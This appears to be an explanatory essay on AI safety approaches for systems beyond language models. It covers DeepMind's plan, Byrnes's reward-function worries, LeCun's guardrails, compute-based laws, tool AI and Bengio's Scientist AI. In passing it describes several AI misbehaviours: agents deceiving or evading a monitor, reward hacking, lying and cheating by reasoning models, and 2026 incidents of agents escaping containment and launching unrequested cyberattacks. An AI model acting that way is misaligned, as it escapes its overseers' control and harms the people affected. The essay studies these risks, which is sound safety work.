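Developers test LLMs for dangerous abilities mostly by prompting them, and they can test thousands of skills this way. To test a planner, somebody has to build a simulated or physical setting for each skill. Games without instructions, like those in ARC-AGI-3, would suit both planners and agents that keep learning. However, an agent that keeps learning could fail a test in March and pass it in June without anyone releasing a new model, so its developers would have to keep testing it for as long as people used it.

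Interpretability research tries to work out what a network has learned by examining its internal numbers. A common tool is the probe, a small program that learns to read a known fact from those numbers, and it can work on any network. JEPA's encoder is a transformer, so many tools built for LLMs should need only modest changes. But an agent that collects its own data may be harder to interpret. In the experiment by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, a JEPA model captured a simulated arm's joint angles much less well when its training data came from an arm pursuing goals.

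Ordinary computer security carries over best to AI systems that aren't language models, because limits on which files, machines and accounts a system can reach work the same way whatever kind of model it uses.

### Google DeepMind's stated assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from general AI, which it defines as AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. An important part of the plan is "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to check alone. Unlike most safety plans, this one states assumptions about the future of AI, including that the current approach to building it will remain dominant for the foreseeable future.

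They give six reasons. More computing power, more data and better algorithms have driven most progress so far. All three could plausibly keep growing at their recent rates until about 2030, when a training run might use $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. They expect this growth to keep producing more capable systems. The current approach also has a large lead in investment and trained staff, its success reduces the incentive to invest in anything else, and they know of no alternative that shows similar promise. They concede that rising costs could push investors towards a cheaper approach.

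The points about investment and staff are good evidence about where researchers will look, but much weaker evidence about what they would find elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues also say what happens if they are wrong. If progress stalls, their plan fails "relatively gracefully", because AI that stops improving is less dangerous. If a new approach replaces the current one, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to "fundamentally reconsider". They treat these as separate possibilities, but a stall could lead to a new approach, because it would remove the main reason they give for the lack of investment in rival approaches.

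DeepMind's assumption that the current approach will continue, however, covers more than LLMs. DeepMind defines that approach as learning and search that use growing computation and data, and its examples include its Go-playing systems as well as LLMs. Silver's agents fit that definition, and LeCun's planner probably does too. Systems that hardly learn at all, or human minds copied onto computers, would violate the assumption. If LeCun is right that LLMs are a dead end, DeepMind's assumption could still be true, but developers would have to replace the safety methods that depend on language.

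The plan also relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that abilities won't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. This lets researchers test their methods on each generation of models before the next arrives. Progress can still be very fast under this assumption if computing power and research effort grow fast too. The assumption would fail if Byrnes's forecast in the previous section came true and a small team went from an obscure method to superintelligence in two years or less.

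### Why Byrnes expects brain-like agents to be harder to align

To align an AI system is to make it pursue what its developers intend. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that this is easier with LLMs because most of their ability comes from imitation. He illustrates the point with made-up probabilities that a model will produce a certain difficult proof:

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| Random weights | $10^{-50}$ |
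| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30% |

Pretraining supplies about 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten, or 95 per cent. Byrnes says 99 per cent, but both figures depend on guesses. He argues that later training mostly selects among behaviours the model has already learned from people.

People who write something kind usually aren't hiding a ruthless scheme, so a model that imitates kind writing will usually stay kind when circumstances change. Training on feedback makes kind answers more common. A judge can't tell sincere kindness from kindness that would end at the first good opportunity, so the training can't separate them, but imitation has already made sincere kindness far more common than the insincere sort.

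Byrnes expects a brain-like agent to learn through reinforcement learning and a model of the world, without imitation. In his example, an agent that sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that people who queue get ice cream. Any desire to have ice cream itself, or to treat Ahmed fairly, would have to come from its reward function, the code that scores how well things are going. Most people have innate drives to fit in and care about others. Byrnes thinks an agent without an equivalent would treat people as one more mechanism to exploit, and would act kindly only while that was useful.

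Writing a good reward function is difficult because the agent learns from what the code measures, even when that differs from what the programmer meant. One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Developers could instead train a second network to recognise bad behaviour and use its output as the reward. Byrnes doesn't think this would work, because an agent that avoids bad behaviour and one that avoids getting caught would earn the same reward. In an LLM, the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps this kind of problem small. A brain-like agent has no useful starting model to stay close to, so it has to learn all its behaviour from the reward.

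He is also sceptical of amplified oversight. Suppose an agent has spent six months building a start-up, learning as it goes. A weaker AI that checks one in every thousand of its decisions won't have learned what the agent has, so it can hardly judge a decision without redoing most of the work.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, disagrees in the comments. He thinks training on feedback, interpretability and security measures against untrusted AI would transfer fairly directly. He also expects any move towards agents like MuZero to be gradual, probably with an LLM as one component, and weaker versions to come before a full general AI. The 2017 backflip supports his view on feedback, although the robot that fooled the camera supports Byrnes's.

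The strength of Byrnes's argument depends mainly on whether the successor starts with human data. If it does, as Greenblatt expects, it may keep some of the advantages of imitation. Byrnes answers that an LLM could reach general AI only by learning much more from reward and by continuing to learn during use, which would weaken the influence of human text. That makes his concern relevant even to people who expect LLMs to lead to general AI. His evidence from current models is weaker, consisting partly of users' reports that models trained to reason lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He accepts that some of this came from faulty training tasks that developers can fix.

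Nobody has built the kind of agent Byrnes describes, so the only working example is the human brain. Most people aren't ruthless, which suggests that a safe reward function exists. Byrnes guesses that the genome encodes human compassion and norm-following in the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what that code is.

### LeCun's claim that his design is controllable

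LeCun expects almost the reverse. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) lists among his goals systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he adds that LLMs rely on fine-tuning. The slides of LeCun (2026) describe a system that searches for actions to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails. One way to write this is

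$$a^{*}=\arg\min_a C(\hat s(a))\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_j(\hat s(a))\le0\ \text{ for every } j,$$

where $\hat s(a)$ is the predicted result of a sequence of actions $a$, $C$ measures how far that result is from completing the task, and each $g_j$ is a guardrail that rises above zero when a plan breaks a rule.

Suppose a kitchen robot must keep its knife at least 0.5 metres from people. The guardrail is 0.5 minus the predicted distance in metres, so a plan that would bring the knife 0.3 metres from someone scores +0.2. The search rejects that plan, no matter how quickly it would chop the onions. An LLM trained to refuse dangerous requests only tends to refuse them, and people sometimes find wording that gets past this training, but no wording would change the robot's rule. This is an advantage over fine-tuning for rules that engineers can measure.

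But someone still has to specify the objective and the guardrails. The distance to a knife is easy to define, but "don't frighten the child" is not, and a system that acts in the world would need many rules like the second. V-JEPA 2's objective was an image of the finished task, which leaves out everything outside the frame. Byrnes raised this objection in a 2023 post about LeCun's 2022 design, which has a place for the objective. He considers deciding what to put there an unsolved problem.

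A guardrail can also only check what the world model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that one dangerous plan in 1,000 is safe, and the search considers 5,000 dangerous plans, about five will pass the guardrail. If cutting corners makes those plans faster, the search will rank them above the safe ones. More searching can make this worse, because the robot has more chances to find a plan that looks safe only because of a prediction error.

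### Laws based on computing power

The European Union's AI Act gives developers of "general-purpose" models duties such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including safety tests, security and reports of serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

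The Commission singles out language because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason". It thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It explicitly excludes models that only play chess or forecast the weather, even if they were trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP. It also excludes models that only transcribe speech, although they produce text.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP on broad data for general uses. Their developers must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold for most models. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, it required reports above $10^{23}$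 operations, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*.

AlphaFold 2's training run used at most $7.5\times10^{21}$ FLOP. V-JEPA 2 used roughly $7\times10^{22}$ at peak chip speed, and Byrnes's guess for a brain-like general AI implies no more than $2\times10^{22}$. Dividing each threshold by these figures gives the minimum factor by which each falls short:

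| Threshold | AlphaFold 2 | V-JEPA 2 | Byrnes's brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose: $10^{23}$ | 13 | 1.4 | 5 |
| EU, systemic risk: $10^{25}$ | 1,300 | 140 | 500 |
| California: $10^{26}$ | 13,000 | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| Revoked US order, biological data: $10^{23}$ | 13 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

At the more realistic estimate of $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, AlphaFold 2 used about 1/33 of the compute at the lowest threshold. AlphaFold isn't a general-purpose model, so this isn't a flaw in laws about such models. The right-hand column is more worrying because, if Byrnes's guess is correct, an AI more dangerous than any before it could fall below all of these thresholds.

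The language criterion could also lead the guidelines to cover one robot's planning system and miss another that does the same job, because of a design choice that has little to do with risk. A larger V-JEPA 2 would exceed $10^{23}$ FLOP but fail the Commission's test, because it still wouldn't generate text, images or video. A world model that generates video from text could pass the test, even if a robot used it for the same planning.

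European law can still cover such cases. The guidelines, which aren't binding, allow a model that fails the usual test to count as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission can designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

This power is useful, but the Commission or its panel first has to discover what a model below the threshold can do. Above the threshold, the developer has to act: once it knows its model will cross, it must tell the Commission within two weeks. Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like AI might take only a couple of weeks.

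A new method might also be added to an existing LLM. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Meta reports about $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which puts the threshold at about $1.3\times10^{25}$. An addition that took $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP would use less than 0.2 per cent of that, so the company would normally not take on those duties, even if the addition changed what the model could do far more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

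Regulators still have good reasons to use compute. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and for LLMs it has been a fair guide to ability. A compute threshold also keeps the list of models manageable. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above $10^{25}$ FLOP. The first model it estimated to be above $10^{26}$ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. It projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it may later take benchmarks into account.

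### How specialised biological models are governed

The revoked US order lowered the threshold for one subject in an attempt to cover specialised models. It would have covered xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model from China that took about $6\times10^{23}$ operations to train. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

However, the threshold would have treated models differently according to how they learn. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised ones such as AlphaFold. ESMC, the language model behind ESMFold2, used more than twice the limit, while AlphaFold 2 used far less than the limit, though both help to predict protein structures. The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch estimates that a general LLM trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP could include all of the roughly 7 billion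 known protein sequences in its training data and avoid both of the order's thresholds, because most of the data would still be text.

Most controls on specialised biological models apply to what people do with the results. Drug regulators examine a medicine's safety whatever software was used to find it, and biosafety rules apply to the laboratory that handles a sample. Companies that make DNA to order can check the order and the customer. In March 2024 more than 90 scientists who design proteins with AI publicly committed to buying DNA only from suppliers that make these checks. Developers can also restrict access to a model or leave sensitive data out of its training. Governments have some influence over the data too, since the US government owns or helps fund many of the largest biological databases, according to CSET.

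Many of these controls are voluntary, and they differ between countries, but they don't depend on guessing which model will matter. Shah and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities might one day come from several components working together, each of them easy to copy. Safeguards built into one component would then achieve little, because someone could replace it with a version that lacks them, but a check on the finished DNA order would still work.

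### Planning without knowing the approach

Suppose a funder of safety research thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that general AI will be built from LLMs. To be as valuable as a method that works on any AI system, a method that works only on LLMs must be about 1.4 times as effective ($1/0.7$). If the funder puts the chance at 30 per cent, the LLM-only method must be about 3.3 times as effective.

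Protecting model weights from theft, limiting what an AI system can access, releasing it in stages and reporting incidents all pass this test easily. So does using AI to repair weaknesses in critical software before attackers find them, which Shah and colleagues include in their plan. But these measures mainly limit the damage an untrustworthy AI can do. Making a successor trustworthy requires research on its particular weaknesses, such as the difficulty of writing a safe reward function. Byrnes wants that research done long before anyone has a brain-like AI to test it on. The work would be wasted if LLMs turn out to be enough and keep their human-like habits, but a few research teams cost very little compared with a data centre.

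A second trigger, based on ability, would improve the laws. A regulator could require safety tests for any system that can, for example, complete a month of unfamiliar professional work without help, whether or not it produces language. But nobody knows a system's abilities until after training, and a developer might avoid looking for them. Compute thresholds give earlier notice, so it makes sense to keep them for LLMs and use the ability test for everything else. DeepMind already links its safeguards against misuse to scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and tries to forecast when a model will reach those scores so that the safeguards are ready by then.

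Safety teams also need to decide in advance which developments should make them revise their plans. One would be the wide use of a model whose weights keep changing as it works, because its test results could soon go out of date. Another would be a large increase in how much of an LLM's ability comes from reward-based training, for the reasons Byrnes gives.

One such sign may already have appeared. Shah and colleagues postponed work on the danger that an AI's goals could drift as it learns during use, partly because models were poor at learning new skills on the spot. They recommended monitoring that ability and mentioned ARC-AGI as a test of it. Since then, LLMs have solved nearly all of the original ARC puzzles and improved rapidly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. DeepMind's reason for postponing the problem is now much weaker than it was in April 2025, although doing well at puzzles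 and games doesn't mean that a model's goals will drift.

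## Specialised systems as a deliberate safety choice

Governments could try to decide which kinds of AI people build, instead of preparing for whichever approach succeeds. Some authors want governments to encourage powerful specialised systems, the best known being AlphaFold, and to hold back AI that is both general and autonomous.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a detailed case for choosing specialised systems on safety grounds. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He defines general AI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and calls AI that lacks this combination and stays under human control "Tool AI". For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a system that answers hard questions on any subject but never acts is general and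 intelligent but not autonomous. Aguirre thinks tools with two of the properties will take a lot of work to manage, but that the most acute risks come from systems with all three.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, holds the same position. He told a conference in Lisbon that general AI is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). In *The Hopium Wars*, his main worry is that general AI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

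Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published an earlier theory of this kind in *Reframing superintelligence* (2019). AI systems come out of research and development and perform tasks, so he expected people to automate one task after another, including the tasks involved in developing AI. He thought researchers were wrong to picture advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He called systems that perform these tasks services. Sotala (2020) quotes a definition of a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would qualify, even though it would need to know a great deal about the world.

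Together, Drexler's services could do everything expected of general AI, because one of them would develop new services to fill any gaps. Drexler (2019) called the idea "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. He was mainly predicting how AI would develop, whereas Aguirre wants laws because he doesn't expect companies to stop at tools.

### Why AlphaFold seems safe

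AlphaFold does one task, has no goals in the world, and produces outputs that people can check. Aguirre's example of a safe narrow system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but the same reasoning applies to AlphaFold, which he mentions mainly for how little computing power it used.

Limiting AlphaFold to one task doesn't limit how people use its results. Aguirre accepts this and says an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

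AlphaFold 2's lack of goals is a better reason to consider it safe. Its training rewarded it for matching known structures, so it couldn't improve its score by influencing what biologists did next. This safety comes from how it was trained rather than from its specialisation. AlphaGo is just as narrow, but its training rewarded winning. That goal is harmless because nothing outside the game counts towards it, whereas a narrow program that trades shares has a goal in the real world and can do damage there.

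Biologists can check an AlphaFold structure by experiment, but nobody will do that for 200 million of them, so most users rely on the confidence scores and later experiments to expose mistakes. How easily people can check an answer depends on the question. Testing whether a molecule sticks to a protein is much quicker than finding out whether blocking that protein helps patients, whatever kind of system suggested the molecule.

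### What tools could do for one disease

Suppose the team that wants a drug for a disease that slowly scars the lungs has only specialised tools. One model predicts how molecules fit a protein, another estimates which molecules are toxic, and a third measures scarring on scans. People read the literature, choose the protein and design the trials.

Suppose such a programme normally takes 12 years: three to choose and confirm a protein, two to find a good molecule and seven to test it in patients. Tools that made the search for a molecule instant would cut the total to ten years. An autonomous AI that also made choosing and confirming the protein instant would cut it to seven, all spent on trials. On these invented numbers, doing without the autonomous AI would make the programme three years longer.

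Relying on specialised tools could also mean more failures. As the earlier illustration suggested, the programme's chance of success depends most on choosing the right protein, and this is the task specialised tools are weakest at.

In one chapter of his essay, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre concedes that cures will take longer without general AI and calls this "a real cost". He argues that cures would be of little use after a global conflict or a social collapse, and that people can still get the benefits of general AI later, once it is safe. This argument is reasonable for humanity as a whole, but it offers much less to people who are already seriously ill.

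Some of the work also needs more than prediction. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. She thinks AI will have to reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed results. That is more than AlphaFold does, but in her proposal scientists still choose which experiments to pursue, and the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. A lung programme run this way could still fit Aguirre's idea of a tool.

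### Why competition favours agents

The best-known objection comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents (AIs that act for themselves) will beat tools in the market because customers want results rather than advice. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Trading firms therefore keep few people involved, which makes it harder to step in when something goes wrong. He says that in chess contests between mixed teams of people and programs, victories from around 2007 came increasingly from exploiting the humans' mistakes.

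The pressure for speed is weaker in the lung programme, because patient trials take most of the time however fast the AI is. But a company with agents could start a hundred such programmes at once, and would be tempted to do so without hiring enough people to supervise them.

Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data learns faster. Suppose the team wants to know which of 1,000 increasing doses is the first to harm lung cells. Testing every dose takes 1,000 experiments, but ten are enough if the team uses each result to choose the next dose, so that every test halves the remaining range. One of his examples is AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing.

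Gwern makes a good case that choosing what to look at helps a system learn, but an AI can do that without the freedom to act in the world at large, so this argument is weaker than the one about markets. A few lines of code can choose the next dose of a drug without being a dangerous agent. Gwern counts even a network's attention to parts of its input as a kind of action, and by that standard AlphaFold is already partly an agent.

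His economic prediction has held up well, since the leading companies have worked hard to build agents and DeepMind now centres its scientific systems on LLMs. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that.

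### Agents that use tools, and people who misuse them

A general tool also differs little from an agent. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have introduced the idea of tool AI in 2011. Karnofsky describes a tool as calculating which action would best serve some purpose and then describing it to the user, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. A programmer can easily turn one into the other by changing the second step.

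*Tools want to become agents* describes a subtler problem. If the lung team asks a general planning tool for the quickest route to a drug, the best plan may be to put the tool in charge of the laboratory. AlphaFold can't suggest this because it doesn't make plans.

But an LLM agent can run AlphaFold, so keeping AlphaFold narrow doesn't keep the whole system narrow. Aguirre approves of combining components if people can follow what each one does. If an autonomous LLM controls them, the same components could become the kind of system he wants to prevent. A law would therefore have to assess the whole system.

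Some tools are dangerous even when no AI agent uses them. The lung team needs a toxicity model to keep poisons out of its drug candidates, but someone else could use the same model to find poisons. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported reversing a drug-design model to favour toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 of them, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of the molecules, but the experiment shows that narrow systems are not automatically safe. Aguirre proposes restricting the public release of powerful tools, since users can usually remove the safeguards from a model they can download.

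### The limits Aguirre proposes

Aguirre responds to the objection about competition by proposing to change companies' incentives to build agents. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm their systems cause, even if nobody can prove they were careless. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that people can reliably control it. The most capable systems would also need a licence, and their developers would have to give numerical safety guarantees before building them.

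He would back these rules with hard limits of $10^{27}$ FLOP on the computation that goes into any AI output and $10^{20}$ FLOP per second on how fast a system can run. By his figures, the second limit is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. He thinks governments could enforce the limits because very few companies make advanced chips, and the chips could block unlicensed work. China and the United States would both have to decide that they didn't want superintelligence.

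AlphaFold 2 used less than a 100,000th of the first limit, so the lung team could keep all its tools. But an agent could also add AlphaFold to its abilities without getting noticeably closer to the limit. Byrnes's hypothetical brain-like AI would use a 50,000th of it.

The limits would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for general AI, after five years a fixed limit would allow performance that once took $2.5^5\approx98$ times as much computation. He admits that the limit wouldn't then be useful for long, and presents it as a way to gain time. The liability rules are the more durable part of his plan because they depend on what a system can do.

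### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to keep AI general but make it non-autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals. It could help researchers, and could also check actions proposed by other AI systems and block dangerous ones.

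In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio discusses the year's incidents in which agents escaped containment and launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He and his colleagues blame such behaviour partly on reinforcement learning and partly on imitation, since people also deceive others and protect themselves. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks imitating people is the main thing that keeps LLMs safe.

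*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The system would learn from text, but software would first separate what people have claimed from what is true. If researchers write that a certain protein drives lung scarring, the data would record only that they made this claim, and when. The system would estimate the probability that the protein really does drive scarring.

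Suppose 10 per cent of candidate proteins really drive the disease, and that researchers publish such a claim for 80 per cent of the real ones and 30 per cent of the others. The probability after reading one paper should be

$$\frac{0.10\times0.80}{0.10\times0.80+0.90\times0.30}\approx0.23.$$

A model that imitates the literature might repeat the claim that the protein drives the disease, whereas Scientist AI should give that claim a probability of 23 per cent. A second network, the Explainer, would generate intermediate statements, such as "the gene becomes active before the scarring starts". The main network would estimate how likely each statement is and use them to improve its answer.

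This could help the lung team choose a protein, the decision that specialised tools handle worst. That choice is also a prediction problem, though a very broad one. The 2025 paper also argues that probabilities are enough to design experiments without a goal-seeking agent. Suppose the team thinks it equally likely that a gene causes the scarring or helps to repair it. By a standard measure of information, an experiment that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time provides 0.53 bits, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time provides 0.03. The first gives more information for the money even at ten times the price, though people would still have to run it.

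For safety, the training process would never take into account what happens after the system gives an answer. It would reward the system only for explaining a fixed set of data, much as AlphaFold's rewarded it for matching known structures. Separate code, which people can inspect, would handle any actions. Before releasing an answer, that code would ask the system how likely harm is if it releases the answer and if it doesn't, and withhold the answer when

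$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}>\alpha.$$

If releasing a recipe raised the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the left side would be about 2.3. This is above a threshold $\alpha$ of 1, so the code would withhold the recipe.

### What LawZero has shown so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero's main published result on safety is a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a system with dangerous hidden aims. The argument is that serious harm would require many wrong answers that all contribute to the same outcome. If a scheme needed 20 errors, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 20 would be $10^{-40}$ if they were independent, but might be close to 1 per cent if a single flaw in training could cause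 them all. The proof therefore depends heavily on the assumption that training doesn't favour such patterns of error.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that someone builds around the system. A company could build such an agent by removing the safety check and connecting the predictor to code that acts on its answers, the same one-step change that Karnofsky described. The paper also lists requirements for the software that separates claims from facts, but doesn't yet provide a finished method.

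According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started with $40 million, about a twenty-fifth of what LeCun's AMI Labs has raised, and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first of these will monitor other companies' AI systems. Bengio says such a monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero therefore hopes to convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges most leading laboratories still prefer agents because they offer the prospect of immediate profits.

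LawZero could still test an early version by asking it how likely drugs were to work in trials that ended after its training data cut-off. If about 23 in every 100 drugs it gave a 23 per cent chance of success did work, and its other estimates were similarly accurate, a lung team would have good reason to consult it about which protein to target.
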